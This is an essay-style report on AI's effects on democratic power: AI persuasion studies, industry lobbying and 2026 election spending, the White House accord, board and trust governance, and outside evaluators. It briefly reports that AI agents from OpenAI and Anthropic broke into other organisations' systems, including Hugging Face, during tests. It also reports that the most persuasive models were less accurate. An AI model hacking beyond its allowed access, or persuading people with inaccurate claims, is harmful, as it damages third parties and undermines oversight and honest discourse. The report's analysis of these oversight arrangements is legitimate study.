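A ruler who still needs millions of supporters may escape their control if support becomes cheap to produce. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs a majority for each policy and can pay to change people's opinions. Large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones. The elite knows it may want a different policy later.

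Suppose that 70% of voters favour free trade and the rest favour tariffs. Moving opinion by 10 points costs $100 million, and moving it by 20 points costs $400 million. The elite wants free trade this year but has an even chance of wanting tariffs next year, and getting its way is worth $500 million. If it waits, it has a 50% chance of needing to spend $400 million, an expected cost of $200 million. It could instead spend $100 million now to reduce support for free trade to 60%. Free trade would still win this year, and switching to tariffs next year would cost only another $100 million, so the expected total is $150 million.

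The elite therefore has a reason to keep voters closely divided, even when it agrees with most of them. Kunievsky calls this a polarization pull. As persuasion becomes cheaper, the elite moves society towards an even split more quickly.

The result changes if a rival elite that always wants tariffs may take power next year. A close division is then dangerous for the present rulers, because the rival could easily tip it. They might prefer to raise support for free trade to 73%. The rival would then have to move opinion by 23 points, which would cost $529 million, more than the policy is worth. Kunievsky finds that competition can make society either more or less divided, depending on where opinion starts and what persuasion costs. In this example, if persuasion became ten times cheaper, the rival would find it worth paying to overturn even unanimous support for free trade.

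The model assumes that an elite can shape opinion, and shows what the elite would then want to do. It also leaves out citizens who notice the manipulation, and newspapers or opposition groups that expose it. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI can shift opinion this much.

### How persuasive AI is

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models and measured their opinions before and after. A model built to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by about 16 percentage points on average, and by 26 points among those who initially disagreed. In the conversations the researchers followed up, at least a third of the effect remained a month later.

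Personal information about the listener made little difference. The models persuaded mainly by filling their answers with facts and claims, and the most persuasive versions were less accurate. Additional training to persuade made models as much as 51% more persuasive, and brought a small open-weight model about level with a leading commercial one. So neither a government nor its opponents would need the best AI to do this.

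Elections are harder to influence than opinions on single issues. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI conversations about candidates. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points. British government research has found AI models more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert human canvassers.

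A shift of even two or three points would decide many elections. But the participants had agreed to talk to an AI about politics, usually for several minutes, and few voters would choose to do that with a program they knew belonged to the other side. They also heard only one argument at a time. In a real campaign both sides would have such models, and much of the effect might cancel out.

The results apply best to a country where one group controls the assistants that most people use every day. People would hear one side for years, from a source they had chosen for other reasons. No experiment has tested that situation. Elections would continue but lose much of their value, because needing voters' agreement does little to constrain a government that can reliably produce it.

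### What would show the claim to be wrong?

The more modest claim is that people win rights more easily when rulers need or fear them. It would be false if unrest, conscription and reliance on taxes were unrelated to when countries widened the vote, and if autocracies with oil became democratic as often as those without it. The English election of 1831 and the oil record since 1980 support the claim. The history of armies gives it only weak support, and Treisman's research suggests that it explains a minority of cases.

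The stronger version of the claim is that rights cannot survive once rulers no longer need many people. A counterexample would be a country that had needed few of its people for work, revenue or defence for several decades, but whose voters still removed governments and passed laws that cost the richest owners a great deal. No such country has existed. Americans kept the right to vote at 18 after the draft ended, and Norway stayed democratic after its government gained a large source of revenue besides taxes, but both governments still needed most adults to work. These cases make it less likely that rights vanish as soon as one need declines, but they don't show what would happen if all three declined together.

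People who hold the stronger version of the claim should also say how long the decline would take. Otherwise they could dismiss every surviving democracy as one that has not failed yet. Suppose taxes on AI profits replaced half of the revenue a democracy had raised from wages. If its parliament spent the next ten years raising taxes on those profits against the owners' opposition, and kept paying for schools whose pupils the economy no longer needed, that would be strong evidence against the claim. It would be evidence for the claim if the countries that had automated the most work and policing were the first to restrict strikes, protests and voting, and otherwise similar countries that had automated less did not restrict them.

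## How much do AI companies shape their own rules?

AI companies have considerable influence over US federal policy. In 2026 the White House cut back a planned review of new AI models after the companies objected, and the safety agreement it later signed with six of them carried no penalties. They have had less success in elections and in the states, some of which have passed laws that much of the industry opposed. The companies also disagree with one another, so one developer may ask for a rule that another developer's president has spent millions to prevent.

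### What policy experts saw in 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three co-authors held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts were Americans who worked in Congress, universities or think tanks, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They mentioned six channels of influence most often:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
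|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists meet officials, often privately or at dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund research and supply the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to engineers and admired executives | 7 |
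| Media capture | Companies sponsor coverage and court journalists | 7 |

AI companies can set the agenda in subtle ways. They told officials that regulation would help China win an AI race, and they published voluntary safety policies that could become the template for later laws. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know far more about them than officials do.

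Most of the experts interviewed did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. Capture is hard to identify without an agreed public interest, and the experts disagreed about what the policy should achieve. They named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews.

The counts measure which channels the experts had noticed and are weak evidence of how much each one changed policy. Wei showed the experts a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have influenced their answers. The study is also partly out of date. Donations came up as an important channel in only four interviews, but AI companies and their investors have since become some of the largest donors in American politics.

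Wei and his co-authors also cite figures on lobbying. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of those in Washington. In Brussels, industry took part in 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023. These figures are good evidence of unequal access, which gives industry an advantage even when officials remain free to refuse its requests.

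### Counting capture in the news

In 2026, researchers led by Abeba Birhane of the AI Accountability Lab listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, retaliation against whistleblowers and exaggerated claims about AI. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles, which came from two very different samples.

The researchers drew the first sample of 25 articles at random from 100 they had selected for dealing with regulation and capture. The second sample was 75 Reuters articles from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first sample and 3% of the second. Officials moving to or from industry jobs appeared in 24% of the first and 5% of the second. How common capture looked therefore depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles.

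Two researchers labelled each article independently. They chose identical mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and shared none for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This corrected some oversights, but they had agreed so little at first that another team could easily have reached a different total.

The list of mechanisms is also so broad that it includes breaking existing laws and complaining about unfair treatment. A company that breaks copyright law may do serious harm without influencing the people who write or enforce the law. Birhane and her colleagues say that they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and that their results cannot link the mechanisms to changes in regulation. The list is still useful for deciding what to investigate.

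### What companies put in public comments

American agencies usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before finalizing it. Some scholars fear that companies could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea using 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

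Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues concluded that companies probably would not gain control of the information that reaches regulators through comments alone. But they did not examine what the agencies did with the evidence, and a company that can meet officials privately has less need to put its best arguments in a public comment.

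### Who spent what in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, competed over AI policy in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation to replace differing state laws, while Public First wanted stricter oversight. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) is the source for the spending and results below, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) is the source for most of the donor information.

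| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by one of its groups |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is misleading because the network mostly supported candidates who were likely to win anyway. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relays reporting by WIRED. They included Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Estimates of what the network and a closely linked group spent on Graham's race range from $2 million to $4.8 million.

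Leading the Future's best-known success was defeating Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. It spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million to help him, so money alone cannot explain the result. The victory also hurt Leading the Future, because many OpenAI employees objected and Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. In November voters elected two other architects of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, both with Public First's support.

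Neither network did much to test whether money could win a close general election. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept finding that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, describe several Democrats who won after campaigning against data centres or technology companies. But Democrats did well across the country, so it is hard to tell how many of these victories had much to do with AI.

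Campaign spending can influence politicians without changing an election's result. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to propose an AI law, and no election record would show it. The industry also needs fewer allies than its opponents do, because a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and a minority can block it. But supporting a candidate does not guarantee loyalty. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

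Public First's money deserves the same scrutiny. Anthropic would have to obey the rules that these candidates support, which is some evidence that it is sincere, but its competitors would have to obey them too. The company could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger in Yandle's terms, supporting the rules on principle while also benefiting from them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who attended the meeting but did not sign.

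The accord describes four layers of protection in each company:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

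Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it has no legal force or penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. Companies do not have to publish the audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies for the US government criticises the wording, noting that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers and that the word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly. The closing lines, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), are a little firmer, stating that the companies "are committed to doing this"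 whether or not the law requires it.

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for their board committees to meet by then. Outsiders will at least be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, but a company that misses the deadline still faces no penalty.

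AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the accord helps the signatories because it mentions that the four layers might later become law. The largest developers already have the safety teams and outside evaluators that smaller rivals would have to pay for. For now, the accord costs those rivals nothing. The argument would be much stronger if Congress applied the same requirements to small developers, but the binding safety requirements in a June 2026 draft bill would cover only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

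*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, one of the signatories, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Attempts to override state laws

Large technology companies have lobbied Congress for a national standard that would override state AI laws. They argue that following different sets of rules slows innovation, while critics fear that a weak national law would replace stronger state ones. The Senate rejected one broad proposal 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reports that supporters twice failed to attach such a measure to unrelated legislation before trying again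 with a package of child safety bills.

In December 2025 Trump tried to achieve the same result by executive order. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones, and he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found in May 2026 that the Justice Department had set up its task force, but that much of the work Trump had assigned to other agencies had stalled.

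Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the Act but before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have caused the change, but the timing alone does not prove it.

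The terms in Congress have become less favourable to companies that want to avoid strict state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bipartisan proposal from June, the draft with the $500 million threshold. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and would have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill by the same two members of Congress, would bar new state obligations for developers in only three areas: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports.

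On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal rules a minimum. States could then keep any law with stronger protections. A company that wanted relief from California's rules would gain very little from such a bill.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which Wiener wrote and Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, shows that a state can regulate AI despite opposition from much of the industry. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Each violation can carry a fine of up to $1 million.

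Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while venture capitalists and technology trade groups opposed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead. According to AI Central, OpenAI has since dropped its opposition to California safety bills. These differences make it hard to call the bill a victory or a defeat for the industry as a whole.

SB 53 is also much weaker than Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The earlier bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut down dangerous models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did some academics and prominent Democrats. Industry pressure may therefore have weakened California's law without preventing it. Newsom gave other reasons for the veto, including that the bill focused on the largest models and might give people a false sense of security about smaller ones.

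### Europe's code and the delay to its AI Act

The European Union adopted a comprehensive AI law in 2024 and has since softened parts of it. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the law. Companies took part in the drafting. The AI Accountability Lab cites critics who argue that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. Some companies still found the final code too demanding. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

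In July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the law's main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The first of these duties will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and others will follow in August 2028. Many European companies had asked for a delay. Officials also had a practical reason to grant one, because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready.

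That reason is partly tied to industry influence, since companies help write the standards. In 2024 an employee of a European think tank told Wei that some companies might be deliberately slowing this work. Minutes and drafts from the standards committees could help settle whether they were. If company representatives repeatedly blocked texts that other members were ready to approve, the industry would have helped create the delay it benefited from. If the committees lacked time and expertise, a postponement might have been sensible whoever asked for it.

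### Why did the White House weaken its June order?

Reporters learned how Trump's executive order on frontier AI changed before he signed it on 2 June 2026, so it is a good case for testing rival explanations. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials by finding thousands of unknown software flaws, and the White House prepared a plan to examine such models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions an early draft that would have made the examination compulsory.

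A later draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model. Companies wanted 14 days, according to TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order*, and the final order allows up to 30, much closer to their request. The order is voluntary and rules out any licensing system. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* adds that the order gives companies significant influence over which models it covers.

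The case for capture is fairly strong if judged by what the industry did. Companies and their allies lobbied against the draft order, and Sacks reportedly phoned Trump to warn him about it. Trump then put off the signing, and the next version was weaker. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the result as the industry's "latest victory". The case is weaker if judged by harm to the public. Cutting the time for government testing was harmful if testers needed 90 days to find dangerous abilities and warn the owners of vulnerable software. But if three weeks was enough, the companies' lobbying may have improved the order.

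Trump may also have sincerely believed that the draft went too far. He had revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, long before this dispute. A dislike of regulation cannot by itself explain why his staff wrote a stricter draft and then changed it within weeks, but Trump may not have known the details until Sacks called. Records showing that he had understood and approved the 90-day version would weaken this explanation. Evidence that he had objected to the draft before hearing from anyone in the industry would support it.

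Sacks mainly argued that the order would hurt the United States in its competition with China. This could explain the shorter review period, since the best Chinese open-weight models trail the leading American ones by three or four months, and a 90-day wait would use up most of that lead. It does less to explain why the order is voluntary, because a compulsory 30-day review would delay a company no longer than a voluntary one it joined. Officials' estimates of the delay would help show whether China was the reason for these terms. So would their decisions on chip exports, where Nvidia's wish to sell to China conflicts with the aim of staying ahead of it. If the administration restricted those sales over Nvidia's objections, it would be more believable when it cited China as its reason for the June order.

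Voters' wishes are the least likely explanation for the weakening. The exit poll came five months later, but it suggests that most people wanted more protection from AI. Public concern may be part of the reason the White House issued an order at all. A poll from May showing that voters preferred a short, voluntary review would change this assessment, particularly if Trump's advisers had discussed it.

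The September accord complicates the case for capture. By then Amodei, Altman and Musk had all publicly supported slowing AI development, yet the accord contained no measure to do so. If the leading developers controlled federal policy, they should have been able to get one. Perhaps they asked for less in private than in public, as Wei and his co-authors found companies often do, or perhaps investors and chipmakers had more influence than developers. Trump may also have been willing to listen to the industry only when it asked for less regulation. Records of the private meetings would help distinguish between these possibilities.

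Industry pressure best explains when the June order changed and by how much, and Trump's existing views probably made him easy to persuade. To call this capture, investigators would also need to know how many days the government's testers had asked for, and whether anyone outside the industry gave the White House a good reason to overrule the testers.

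## Do public participation, company boards and outside audits stay independent?

AI companies have also set up checks on themselves. They have asked members of the public how their models should behave, given boards and trusts power over executives, and let outside researchers examine unreleased systems. Any of these could become the kind of co-optation that Selznick described at the Tennessee Valley Authority. Whether that happens depends largely on who sets the agenda, who pays, who can publish and who can stop a decision.

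### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein had advised the US housing department on citizen participation when she published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Federal programmes were rebuilding poor city neighbourhoods at the time, and officials had to involve the residents. Arnstein ranked eight forms of involvement by how much power residents had over the result:

- At the bottom are manipulation and therapy. Officials put residents on powerless committees to win their support, or treat their complaints as a fault in the residents themselves.
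- Informing, consultation and placation come next. Arnstein called these tokenism, because residents can hear and be heard but officials still decide.
- At the top are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Residents can bargain with officials, outvote them or run a programme themselves.

Arnstein's ladder measures how much power citizens have, so an agency can hold many meetings without moving up a rung. Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification, since residents disagree among themselves and so do officials. Critics of citizen control also complained that it was inefficient and that opportunists could exploit it. AI adds a further difficulty, because a chatbot with users in every country has no neighbourhood to which its maker could hand control.

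### Asking the public how AI should behave

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, meaning a list of principles that developers train a model to follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers kept statements with support across the groups. They merged duplicates, reworded what remained to suit the training method, and trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's.

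The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public put more weight on impartiality and on making AI accessible to disabled people. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias and was just as good at language and mathematics. By the time Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

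Anthropic helped to choose the question, and it alone decided what to adopt. The researchers also removed statements they considered hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible. Participants could propose rules for a chatbot but could not stop its release. Because rules needed broad agreement, a rule that mattered greatly to 5% of people would probably fail if the rest were indifferent or opposed, even if those 5% were the people most at risk.

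OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, also launched in 2023, gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to design and test ways for the public to deliberate about AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries had applied. OpenAI said at the start that the results would not bind it. Early in 2024 it formed a team to build on the work, and in 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people about its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. It changed some passages as a result and declined to change others.

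Both experiments count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, but consultation can be useful. The public noticed things that Anthropic's staff had left out, and outsiders could compare the two constitutions because Anthropic published them. A binding vote would also be hard to justify, because a thousand survey participants answer to nobody and the company would remain legally responsible for whatever they chose. Consultation becomes a problem when a company presents it as democratic control.

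### How official records can filter out refusal

Public agencies have consulted people about AI for longer than AI companies have. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that these consultations change so little partly because of how agencies record them. An agency has to show that it consulted people, so it counts meetings and sorts comments into categories it chose beforehand. These categories have room for a request for better data security, but usually not for a demand not to use the system at all. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap, and they think it can occur even when every official is sincere.

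The researchers examined 22 documents from three American cases. For each, they noted whose voices were included, which words described the public's contribution, how officials justified the decision, and where in the text the public appeared. They also looked for objections that community groups had raised elsewhere but the official documents omitted.

Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a program that scores families when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect. In its published answers to common questions, the county calls community engagement a priority and mentions six meetings about the project. A separate evaluation lists the outsiders the county consulted, including service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents shows that the families whose data the program uses took part. Affected families had told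 other researchers that they objected to the program treating poverty as a sign of danger. Pandey and Saxena found no official document in which the county considered that objection. An ethics review examined the program's accuracy and concluded that it would be hard to argue against using the most accurate program.

Detroit's police department signed a contract for face recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. At a council meeting in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty said the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councilman replied that victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool, and the council extended the contract. In 2021 the council passed an ordinance requiring a hearing and a vote before the city adopted new surveillance technology. But the ordinance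 made an exception for "exigent circumstances" and, according to Pandey and Saxena, let the police decide what qualified.

Oakland, California, did better. Residents who had fought a surveillance centre at the city's port won a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. Under a later ordinance, the council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial escape from the trap to four conditions:

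1. The power to refuse was in law before any particular consultation began.
2. The reviewing body was independent of the police.
3. The police had to justify the technology, whereas elsewhere residents had to show that it was harmful.
4. The police had to report on its use every year.

The commission can only advise, so the power to refuse belongs to the elected council. The council used that power in July 2019 when, with the commission's support, it banned city departments from using face recognition. But the commission has only nine volunteers and no full-time staff. In 2021 the campaign group Secure Justice sued, alleging that the police and the city attorney had failed to hand over documents the commission had asked for.

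Three cases cannot establish how often agencies filter out refusal, and the Detroit case is weak evidence about records. Pandey and Saxena cite a radio station's report of the 2020 meeting rather than the council's own minutes. The councilman also heard Petty's objection before he disagreed with it, and a council can listen fully to people and still vote against them. Allegheny is more convincing because the families' objection never reached a body that had to answer it. Pandey and Saxena say a well-designed consultation that held an agency to account without any outside legal authority would refute them, but they found no example in the studies they reviewed.

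### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

A board should be a stronger check than a public consultation, because directors can dismiss the people they supervise. When OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, its original non-profit stayed in control. On 17 November 2023, four of the non-profit's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

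Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman left the board. The directors had the formal power to decide who ran OpenAI, but the employees and Microsoft could take away most of what made it valuable.

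Money may not fully explain the revolt. The directors gave staff very little explanation, so nobody knows whether the dismissal would have lasted if they had justified it better. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about product safety. The old board had also relied on management for information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

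In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which its non-profit would own shares in the company but no longer control it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged the plan in court. After talks with them and public opposition from former employees and others, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control.

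Under the structure completed that October, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The Foundation initially held about 26% of the company's shares, and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt a model's release. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, although most of the Foundation's other directors serve on both.

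A halt could also cost the Foundation a great deal, since its shares in the company were worth about $130 billion in October 2025. If a delay cut the company's value by 2%, the Foundation would lose $2.6 billion that it could have spent on charity. Directors might still accept the loss, but they would have to put safety ahead of both the company's profits and the Foundation's charitable work. They would also have to expect investors and employees to support the decision, which the directors in 2023 could not.

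### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by giving people who own no shares in the company the power to choose directors. Under the arrangement, which it described publicly in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and a majority of them within four years. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. By the spring of 2026, the trustees had appointed a majority of the board.

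The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot veto a model or a contract. They can only choose directors and wait for them to act, which may be too slow if the danger is urgent. Their independence is also limited because a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without their consent. Anthropic defended this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, and said the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Zach Stein-Perlman objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* (2024) that outsiders could not judge the arrangement without knowing how large that majority was.

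The same rule may matter more once outside investors can buy shares freely. NDTV reported in early November 2026 that Anthropic was planning what could be the largest share offering in history. New shareholders could strengthen the Trust if their votes were too scattered to reach the required majority, but a few large funds could weaken it if they agreed that it was costing them money. Companies usually adopt new charters when they go public, so the Trust's power will depend on the terms in force after the sale.

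Choosing directors is still a real power, and trustees who never have to sell shares can think about the long run. But the Trust has not yet faced a public test like the one OpenAI's board failed in 2023. Appointing well-qualified directors doesn't show that it could make an unpopular decision last.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Directors need someone to tell them what executives leave out. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Amodei and Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's, though their approaches differed.

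On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, an outside evaluator, were working inside the company. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they can see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the six as they would with a colleague. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

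On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, gives the terms for Apollo, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for Transluce.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
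| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past results |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
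| If they disagree | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce can appeal to the Safety and Security Committee |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". METR's work at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in one large training run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed broader work. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks its role looks more like contract work than an audit.

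Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time for the company to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding about how managers behaved. A fixed deadline would prevent long delays.

### What evaluators risk by being critical

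Like METR, Transluce takes no payment from the companies for this work. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But evaluators also need the companies' permission to do further evaluations, which donors can't give them.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack illustrates the pressure on auditors. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The researchers were originally going to have two days at OpenAI, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they eventually got six and, after pointing out gaps, received a more complete set of transcripts on the last visit. They then changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to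 OpenAI's comments. They said that the redactions and edits had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but also that they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators in after an incident, a worry that could influence a report without any threat from OpenAI.

Evaluators can still criticize developers publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly said that an Anthropic report had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. METR probably has more freedom than most evaluators because it has its own donors and several developers want its work. A small evaluator with one client would find it harder to publish the same criticism.

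Evaluators' rights to publish their findings have improved quickly. In June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed a letter demanding that evaluators control their own findings. The letter and the press coverage may have contributed to the improvement, but so may Amodei's earlier promise.

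Redactions can still have much the same effect as a veto. In its study of Anthropic's pace of progress, METR disclosed that the company had redacted some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk, so readers had to take those conclusions partly on trust.

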